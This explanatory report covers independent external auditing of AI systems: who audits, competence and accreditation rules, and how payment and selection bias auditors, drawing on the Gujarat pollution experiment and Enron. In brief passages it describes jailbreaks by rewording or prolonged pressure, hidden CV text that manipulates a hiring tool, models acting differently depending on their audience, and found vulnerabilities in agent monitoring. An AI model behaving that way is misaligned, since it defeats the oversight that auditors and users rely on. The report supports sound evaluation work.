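# Independent External Auditors of AI Systems: Who They Are, What Rules They Follow and How They Assess

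## What does an external AI auditor do, and who acts as one?

An external AI auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI company that checks the company's systems, practices or claims and reports what it finds. Audits cover everyday tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, as well as frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), where the concern may be cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The closest precedent is financial auditing, in which outside accountants examine a company's books and publish an opinion for investors, who never see the books themselves.

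AI raises a similar problem, because the public cannot see much of what determines whether a system is safe or fair. A rejected applicant cannot tell what data the software learned from or why it ranked applicants as it did. A chatbot's users see its answers, but not the tests it failed during development or why the company decided to release it. Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

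Developers test their own models and know them better than anyone else, but they also have reasons to be lenient. A company that competes on capability and speed must judge whether its own product is too risky to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this conflict can push safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. It adds that close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts, and it cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about manufacturers that certify too much of their own work. At a workshop recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

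Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so the argument also serves their interests. But developers have accepted at least part of it. Anthropic now says it aims to close the gap between what outside evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its product. "Third-party" has two competing definitions. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of AI audits under European law, reserves the term for organisations that have no contract with the developer, so consultants and specialist firms that the developer hires are second parties. The international standards for testing and certification use the other. Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, defines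 a third party as independent of whoever provides the product and of anyone with an interest in using it, and does not mention contracts.

A laboratory that certifies toasters for a fee from the manufacturer can be a third party under the standards, but it is a second party under the academic definition. The same is true of a research group that tests a model under an agreement with its developer. Writers on frontier models mostly use the looser definition, so when a company announces that a third party has assessed its model, readers cannot tell from that phrase alone whether the assessor had a contract.

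Auditors who are more independent of a company usually have less access to its internal information. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) says that a company's own auditors see internal documents and data but lack independence, outsiders may have to rely on public data, and contractors fall somewhere in between.

### Audits and the checks that resemble them

An evaluation consists of one or more tests that measure what an AI system can do or tends to do. Suppose hiring software shortlists 30 of every 100 women who apply and 40 of every 100 men. An evaluation produces those two rates and their ratio, 0.75. An audit compares the ratio with a stated criterion, such as a minimum of 0.8, and concludes that the tool fails. The auditor may also examine the vendor's records and check whether the applicants in the test resemble the people who actually apply. New York City requires independent audits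 of some hiring software.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats a verdict, such as pass or fail, as essential because it gives the people who rely on an audit something to act on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard, and attention to the risks of the whole system as well as its parts. Few of the audits it reviews meet these conditions. Most had no independent outside auditor, and more than 66% were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that this work is closer to evaluation than to formal audit.

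In red teaming, a tester acts as an attacker and tries to make the system fail, for example by rewording a forbidden request or by pressing the model over a long conversation until it stops refusing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that calls this adversarial testing, cautions that results depend heavily on the testers' skill. Testers can therefore prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

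Certification ends in a formal statement that a product, service or process meets a standard. ISO/IEC (2012), the standard for bodies that certify products, treats certification as third-party work and allows the certifier to be governmental or private. In accreditation, an authority recognises the certifier itself as competent and impartial.

Government inspectors act under public authority and do not need the company's consent. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) contrasts two laws on online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an independent organisation audits each of the largest platforms every year. The UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, commission a report from an outside expert and also send in its own authorised people to inspect and audit.

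Applied to hiring software and to a frontier model, the five checks would look at different things:

| Check | Software that ranks job applicants | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How often it shortlists men and women with equivalent CVs | How many difficult programming tasks it completes |
| Red teaming | Whether hidden text in a CV can push an applicant to the top | Whether a disguised request can obtain help with a weapon |
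| Audit | Whether its results and the vendor's records meet stated fairness criteria | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claim that risk is low, and whether the developer followed its own safety policy |
| Certification | Whether the product meets every requirement of a published standard | Whether the developer's information security meets a published standard |
| Government inspection | Whether the vendor or the employer has broken the law | Whether the developer has met its legal duties |

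Two pieces of work on Anthropic's models show the difference between the first and third rows. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. The tasks were too few and too easy for the results alone to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also drew on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

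METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) started instead with a claim by the company. METR read a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is much closer to an audit because the reviewers tested a company's conclusion against evidence and a stated threshold.

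### Who does the work

METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access that they provide. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, another nonprofit, studies, among other things, how models change their behaviour depending on who they believe they are talking to.

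More recently, commercial firms have begun auditing frontier AI models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

Certification bodies have a longer history outside AI. Underwriters Laboratories tests consumer products for companies that want a trusted mark. The EU's AI Act gives a similar role to notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to check whether products comply. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that a notified body examines technical documentation and development procedures, citing biometric systems such as facial recognition as an example. Hiring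 software also counts as high-risk under the Act, but a notified body is involved only in certain cases.

Governments have built their own testing institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Brundage and colleagues, both have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. AISI (2026) reported that an international network of such institutes has completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to keep enough experts and to match the pace of the industry, and that a single public auditor would concentrate too much power. The problems the two institutes have already found cast some doubt on the argument about expertise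 and pace, but the concern about concentrated power would remain even if governments could hire all the experts they needed.

Some outsiders examine AI systems without being invited by the company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) counts academics, civil society groups and investigative journalists among those who already oversee algorithmic systems. The standard example is the news organisation ProPublica, which examined COMPAS, software that the US justice system uses to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and found bias against defendants of colour. Stricter definitions of an audit exclude investigations that lack adequate access to the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, for example, requires formal access. That seems reasonable for a check that ends in a pass or a fail, but it excludes scrutiny that companies cannot refuse or edit.

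### What developers want from outsiders

In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum named three purposes for third-party assessments. The first is confirmation, in which the assessor uses the developer's own framework to check whether the developer's conclusions hold. The assessor may rerun tests, especially those with results close to a danger threshold, or review their design, for example by checking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A broader review examines the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. METR's review of the risk report is of this kind.

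The second purpose is robustness. The outsider checks the developer's conclusions using different methods, either its own set of tests or an attack on the safeguards. If two groups reach the same answer in different ways, that answer deserves more confidence. The third purpose is supplementation, in which the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, as when biosecurity specialists design a test for the developer's internal use.

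These categories are useful, but they come from the industry being assessed. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it presents the report mainly as a description of practices that its member firms use or have considered. Developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply those outsiders look. Supplementation in particular is closer to consultancy than to oversight, since it need not produce any judgement on the developer. The report also expressly excludes broader AI auditing from its scope.

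### When an evaluator is not an auditor

People described METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which was online by May 2024, METR wrote that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations because confidentiality agreements covered everything, and METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed, either, that the findings would inform a decision to release. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. On GPT-4, the testers could not train the model further and never saw the version that OpenAI released.

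By January 2026, the meaning of "audit" had shifted. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. These levels grade how much confidence an audit can support. Yet they also wrote that frontier AI auditing in its full sense does not exist. METR now calls such work "applied assessments", and Krywko found in September 2026 that no standard yet defined a rigorous audit. METR's earlier list of what was missing is therefore a better guide to the strength of outside work than the label on it.

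An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Most outside evaluators had only this level of access at the end of 2025. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's internal computations and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final checkpoint, the last version saved during training, come too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is already using a model internally. This is one reason for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer for a period.

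Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the report had been redacted.

Readers who cannot see the missing evidence have to judge the auditor instead, by who works for it and funds it, what rules determine what it may inspect and publish, and how it reaches its findings.

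## Who should be on an audit team, and who checks their competence?

An audit of an AI system draws on at least six kinds of expertise: machine learning, test design and statistics, security, law, audit practice, and knowledge of the field where people use the system. Few people have all six. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that British firms struggle to hire staff with the full range of skills. "Assurance" is the British term for measuring and reporting whether an AI system deserves trust, and it includes auditing.

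The earlier example of hiring software, which shortlisted 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, shows why an auditor needs to know statistics. In a sample that small, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in seven, even if the software treated both groups identically. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men and the same two rates, a gap that wide would appear by chance about three times in a million. The ratio of the two rates is below the 0.8 minimum in both cases, but only the larger sample gives strong evidence of a real difference.

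Auditors need knowledge of the field to decide what to test. In an interview with fathomai in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence gave the example of a product that needs quite different tests depending on whether the company sells it to adults or to children. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites a method for auditing radiology software in which a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reading every case the software got wrong.

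An audit of a hiring tool and an assessment of whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon need the same six kinds of expertise, but mostly from different people:

| Expertise | Hiring tool | Biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Finding which details in a CV drive the ranking, including stand-ins for sex or ethnicity | Drawing out the model's best performance, so that clumsy prompts do not make it look harmless |
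| Test design and statistics | Comparing shortlisting rates between groups and ruling out chance | Comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet |
| Security | Protecting applicants' personal data | Attacking the model's safeguards and keeping dangerous answers from leaking |
| Law | Discrimination, employment and data protection law | Rules on dangerous pathogens and on handling sensitive information |
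| Audit practice | Tracing the vendor's figures back to the original records | Tracing the developer's conclusion back to its test results |
| Knowledge of the field | Recruitment, and whether the ranking criteria predict performance in the job | Virology or microbiology, and which laboratory steps usually defeat a beginner |

People who know both audit practice and machine learning are hard to find. According to fathomai, one community understands independence, evidence and what it means to take responsibility for a written opinion, while another understands how AI systems fail and how to detect those failures. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, thinks neither has yet engaged seriously enough with the other's work.

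A single organisation may not be enough to audit a frontier model. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to bring in several organisations to cover the main areas of risk, each with deep technical expertise in its own area. It also calls for evaluators to be free to report disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. Reporting these disagreements would also help readers, since a second team may notice a mistake that the first lacked the training to see.

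### What existing rules require of auditing bodies

The most specific international rules concern certificates for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A company can seek such a certificate under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025, ISO published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that issue these certificates (ISO, 2025). It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

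BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British national standards body's sales page for the document, explains that the standard sets a level of expertise for each role in the certification body because the market is new. ISO's contents list separates generic from specific technical competence and includes clauses on how staff demonstrate their knowledge and on the use of outside experts. Nearly half of the standard's 31 pages cover how long an audit should take, which is sensible to regulate because a certifier competing on price can most easily save money by cutting days. Meeting the standard shows that a certification body can judge how a company manages AI, which is a different skill from testing the AI itself.

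*Article 31* of the EU's AI Act (official text at the AI Act Service Desk) sets requirements for notified bodies. A notified body must have permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data. It must also have enough in-house expertise to evaluate any work it contracts out. It must carry liability insurance and follow conflict-of-interest rules, including a ban on consultancy that could compromise its judgement.

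The Act also provides for checks on the bodies that assess AI systems. Under Article 30, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, a national authority may put forward only bodies that satisfy Article 31, and must send the European Commission details of their competence. The Commission must investigate where there is reason to doubt a body's competence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*. A separate Mishcon de Reya entry reproduces the rules for the national authorities, which must have enough competent staff and may not let the officials who assess an applicant also decide on its application.

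Requirements for evaluators of frontier models are looser. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code calls for "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators, a phrase open to interpretation. Developers write their own criteria for selecting these evaluators, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they must publish those criteria and give enough outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release.

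The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has started work on its own criteria. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited people with a record of evaluating such models or writing influential work on the subject. Relevant experience included red teaming, white-box evaluations and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July 2026.

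At a workshop, the AI Office presented a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, says evaluators should know the risk they are assessing, be skilled in evaluation, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were positive overall but raised concerns, and they suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes its report as its current view, which may change. Some participants may later be scored under criteria they helped to shape, although it is hard to see who else could have advised on them.

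### Audits without an outside auditor

Rules about an auditor's competence are of little use if there is no outside auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, an August 2026 review of system integration audits, found that most audits in its sample lacked one. System integration audits check how an AI model works with other software, its users and the organisation around it. An example would be an audit of how doctors act on a diagnostic tool's recommendations when deciding which patients to see first.

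The researchers searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After they removed duplicates and retracted papers, two of the three reviewers voted on whether to include each document, and all three discussed any disagreement. Reviewers agreed on 82% of the first 50 documents. Screening left 58 documents, from which the researchers recorded who took part in each audit and in what role.

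Only 26 of the 58 audits in the review used the word "auditor", and most of those did not specify the auditor's position or qualifications. Developers of the system took part in 27 audits, experts in the field of use in 26, and end-users in 23. In 38 audits, people in several roles shared the work, which often left it unclear who led the audit and who was responsible for the result. Nearly three-quarters of the audits took an internal approach. The review does not give the exact number that lacked an independent outsider, but it contrasts them with aviation, where third-party auditors must complete a specified course of training.

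These counts describe research papers more than the market for audits. The searches ended two years ago, and only 17 of the documents deal with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Developers often took part in the audits because they already had access to the data and the model, which may explain why insiders dominate. Requiring outsiders will therefore achieve little unless they get access as well.

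### Who has the means to evaluate

Auditors can have the right skills and still depend on someone else to run their tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independence requires three things: freedom to choose methods and publish findings, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts long enough to keep testing. Their PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, the power to control the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

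From more than 200 candidate sources, the researchers selected twelve African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. Three of them coded each project separately and then settled their differences. In four projects, outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design, while Africans mainly supplied data, labour or some of the tasks. In five, African teams led the design but did not control the resources needed to run or sustain an evaluation. In the other three, African teams led the design and controlled at least part of the resources. Only two projects reached a high degree of independence: a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text.

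Some studies needed little money for computing. Sunbird's used only about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips. Another project, led from Barcelona, used a single consumer-grade graphics card to test software that reads fetal ultrasound scans, with images from hospitals in five African countries. African clinicians and researchers received credit for collecting the images, but none designed the evaluation or analysed its results. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

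They then examined three joint tests by ten members of an international network of government AI institutes. In each test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by labelling and analysing answers in Kiswahili and later built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three tests. There is also no record that Canada, a high-income country, ran one, so national income cannot fully explain which institutes ran the models. In the third test, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An audit team recruited in London or San Francisco could have all six kinds of expertise on paper and still miss errors that a Kiswahili speaker would notice immediately.

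The researchers acknowledge most of the limits of this evidence. They relied on documents, so some roles may have existed without being recorded, and Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. The framework's definition of independence includes the ability to run tests, so it is unsurprising that teams with their own resources score higher. The twelve cases are more useful as examples of how dependence arises than as a measure of how common it is.

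### Three ways to approve auditors

State-recognised accreditation applies to organisations. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has been developing it for bodies that certify AI management systems. In September 2025, a first group of seven certifiers was close to completing the process and another twelve were in progress. UKAS assessors were watching certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India, which gives better evidence of competence than reading a firm's description of its methods. However, the scheme covers management systems, so it does not show that a firm can test a frontier model.

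The UK government prefers to start with professional registration, which applies to individuals, as in medicine or law. It also considered accrediting firms and certifying their methods, but judged the market too immature for either to work well yet. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, reports that a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, began work in June 2026. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills each role needs, and map the information auditors need from clients. Certification would follow, probably beginning with AI auditors.

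Private credentials already exist, such as PECB's lead auditor certification for ISO/IEC 42001. But the UK government found in 2025 that the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Registration also does little to show whether a team has the right mix of expertise, since six registered auditors could all have the same background and include no virologist.

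The third option is to license private verification bodies, so that only approved organisations may issue a verdict with legal weight. The usual model is financial auditing, which has licensed accountants and a public board that oversees audit firms. The EU's notified bodies are already close to this model, since they can be private organisations but need a public authority's approval. Licensing is the most forceful of the three options, because an auditor that loses its licence can no longer issue those verdicts. It also depends most on the state's expertise, since officials have to recognise a poor audit before they can punish one.

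### Is it too early to accredit auditors?

One objection to accreditation is that it could lock in weak methods. There are few settled methods to accredit, and Brown told fathomai that the field is "still the Wild West", with no firm standard for sufficient testing. The UK government warns that certifying methods now could imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to update their work. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report that found as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm, a problem that official approval of those tools would make worse.

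The other objection is that small organisations could not afford it. In cybersecurity, Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Adan and colleagues argue that such standards have come mainly from organisations that already have the resources to meet them. None of the eight evaluations with African involvement that they could compare with AEF-1 documented all of its conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

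Waiting also has drawbacks. Brown would build accreditation before anything else, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown runs an audit firm and would probably benefit from accreditation, but clients do have this problem. Large companies currently find evaluators through reputation and personal contacts, which also favours established ones over newcomers.

The case against early approval is strongest for testing methods, which may be out of date within a year. It is much weaker for independence, relevant experience and the ability to explain how the evidence supports a conclusion, because these don't depend on a particular test. An accreditor could check these qualities now, for one type of audit at a time, and leave methods open to revision. Small specialist groups could join a larger accredited team as outside experts, as ISO/IEC 42006 already allows for certifiers,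 but they would then depend on the larger firm for work and for the right to publish.

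## How do payment and selection affect an auditor's judgement?

Even a competent auditor may hesitate to report something that would make it lose a client. In most audit markets, the company under review chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire it again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that companies hired their auditors directly in every market they knew of.

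Suppose the maker of a hiring tool needs an audit every year and can choose between a strict firm and a lenient one. The strict firm reports that the tool fails, so the maker has to repair it or lose sales, and the next year it hires the lenient firm. Other companies notice which firm gives less trouble, so even without bribery, the lenient firm gains clients and the strict one has to soften its findings or shrink. Price competition also favours the lenient firm, because thorough testing is expensive and a client that only wants a favourable report has no reason to pay for it.

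A hypothetical example shows how strongly fees can tempt an auditor to be lenient. An auditor earns $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. If a critical report creates a 50% chance that the client will leave, the report costs the auditor $500,000 in expected fees. A lenient report costs the auditor money only if someone discovers that it was too lenient. If the chance of discovery is 2% and the resulting loss is $5 million, the expected cost is $100,000. The auditor is better off financially being lenient unless discovery becomes more likely, the penalty grows, or the client loses the power to leave.

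Credit ratings offer some evidence that the amount of money involved affects auditors' judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The bias need not be deliberate. Psychological research that Duflo and colleagues also cite suggests that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

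### Auditors who take no fee

An auditor that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses their models free of charge. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several developers also gave it continuing free access for research unconnected with any particular evaluation. A developer that disliked METR's findings could offer it less access next time, offer access later, or invite someone else.

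An evaluator of frontier models that loses one developer as a client has few others to turn to. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Falling out with one of them may mean losing access to a large part of the field, whereas an auditor of hiring software can look for another client among many vendors. The frontier evaluator therefore has a reason to keep relations friendly, perhaps by choosing a less contentious question or accepting a redaction it would otherwise fight.

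The pressure varies with how much an organisation needs official relationships with developers. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, agreed that the tension was concerning. But the commenter thought Redwood was mostly free of it, because losing these relationships would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood can do much of its research without a developer's invitation, whereas an organisation that mainly assesses unreleased models needs developers to give it access.

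Auditors that depend on AI companies sometimes still publish findings those companies may not welcome. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published a similar account of OpenAI's monitoring in October. These reports show that METR can publish unwelcome findings and keep its access, but not which questions it decided not to press.

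### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change an auditor's incentives comes from audits of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required certain highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The rules contained many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

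The safeguards did not work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some audits sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

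- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the engineers would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

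To measure accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant and divided it by the usual spread of that pollutant's readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the engineers' repeat readings on average.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors had apparently been inventing figures that would pass without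 attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the reform is unlikely to have worked only by attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

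About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with the new arrangement was lower than at the comparison plants by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

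The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. They had the most reason to reduce pollution, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

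The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, a plant can still look for a lenient auditor, and without repeat checks, an auditor can take the higher fee and still invent readings. Accuracy pay probably had an effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped when it was introduced at the start of the second year, but other changes at the same time could have contributed.

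### What carries over to AI

The most important finding for AI is that the same firms behaved differently under different contracts, which suggests that an auditor's contract terms deserve as much attention as its character or qualifications. Gujarat's auditors invented data even though they already had certificates and technical degrees and were subject to a rotation rule.

Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. An engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney and compare two numbers, but two teams assessing whether a frontier model is dangerous may use different tests and disagree for good reasons. The developer may also have changed the model between assessments. Paying auditors to match a second team could then reward them for agreeing with the usual view, which would be a poor way to find new kinds of risk. A reviewer could still check whether the auditor ran the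 tests it reported, whether another team gets the same scores from the same saved model, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. The experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year. Random assignment might also work for hiring software, which has many vendors and simple measures such as the ratio of shortlisting rates. Frontier models have only a handful of developers and not many more competent evaluators. An assessor may also spend months learning a developer's internal systems. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in financial auditing and suggested assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

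The largest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI audits is the regulator's power. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close if it failed to submit an audit. An AI developer that can refuse an assigned auditor, or show it very little, keeps much of its influence over the audit regardless of who pays.

### What financial auditing changed after Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and many employees lost their jobs and pensions.

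The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created an oversight board, a private nonprofit corporation that decides which firms may audit public companies, and investigates and fines those firms. It limited the consulting that an auditor may sell to a company it audits. It also made the partner in charge of an audit hand over to a colleague after five years, although the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, testified that companies should also have to change audit firms, but Congress did not require it.

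There is some evidence that the oversight board helped. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the board began inspecting auditors. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, though this does not prove that the figures were more accurate. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

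The limit on consulting would be the easiest of these rules to copy. AI developers already hire outside specialists to design tests for internal use, and specialists who later audit the same developer may have to judge their own work. Rotating partners would be less useful, because an evaluator may have only two or three people who know a developer's systems well.

### Who could pay for AI audits

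In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal body that would act as an intermediary between developers and auditors. The table compares this clearinghouse with four other ways to pay for audits.

| Funding model | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The developer | The developer | The auditor wants to be hired again |
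| Philanthropy | The auditor and the developer, by agreement | Donors | The developer controls access, and donors can favour some risks over others |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Developers may influence the fund or stop contributing |
| Public money | A government body | Taxpayers | Budgets and political priorities change |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Developers may stay out, and politicians may influence the clearinghouse |

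Developer fees can fund work on a scale that donors would struggle to match, as Anthropic's billion-dollar arrangement with Accenture shows. But they also leave the auditor's incentive to please the developer fully in place. When the US telecommunications agency NTIA consulted on AI accountability, commenters warned that auditors can become captured by the companies that hire them, according to its *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024).

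Other customers could weaken that incentive if they relied on the audit and had money at risk. Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote frontier audits, said that corporate buyers, insurers and investors might all demand them (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). An insurer that accepts a lenient audit may later have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to insist on a strict one. But insurers also have their own interests. One of AVERI's donors is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards auditors would check compliance with.

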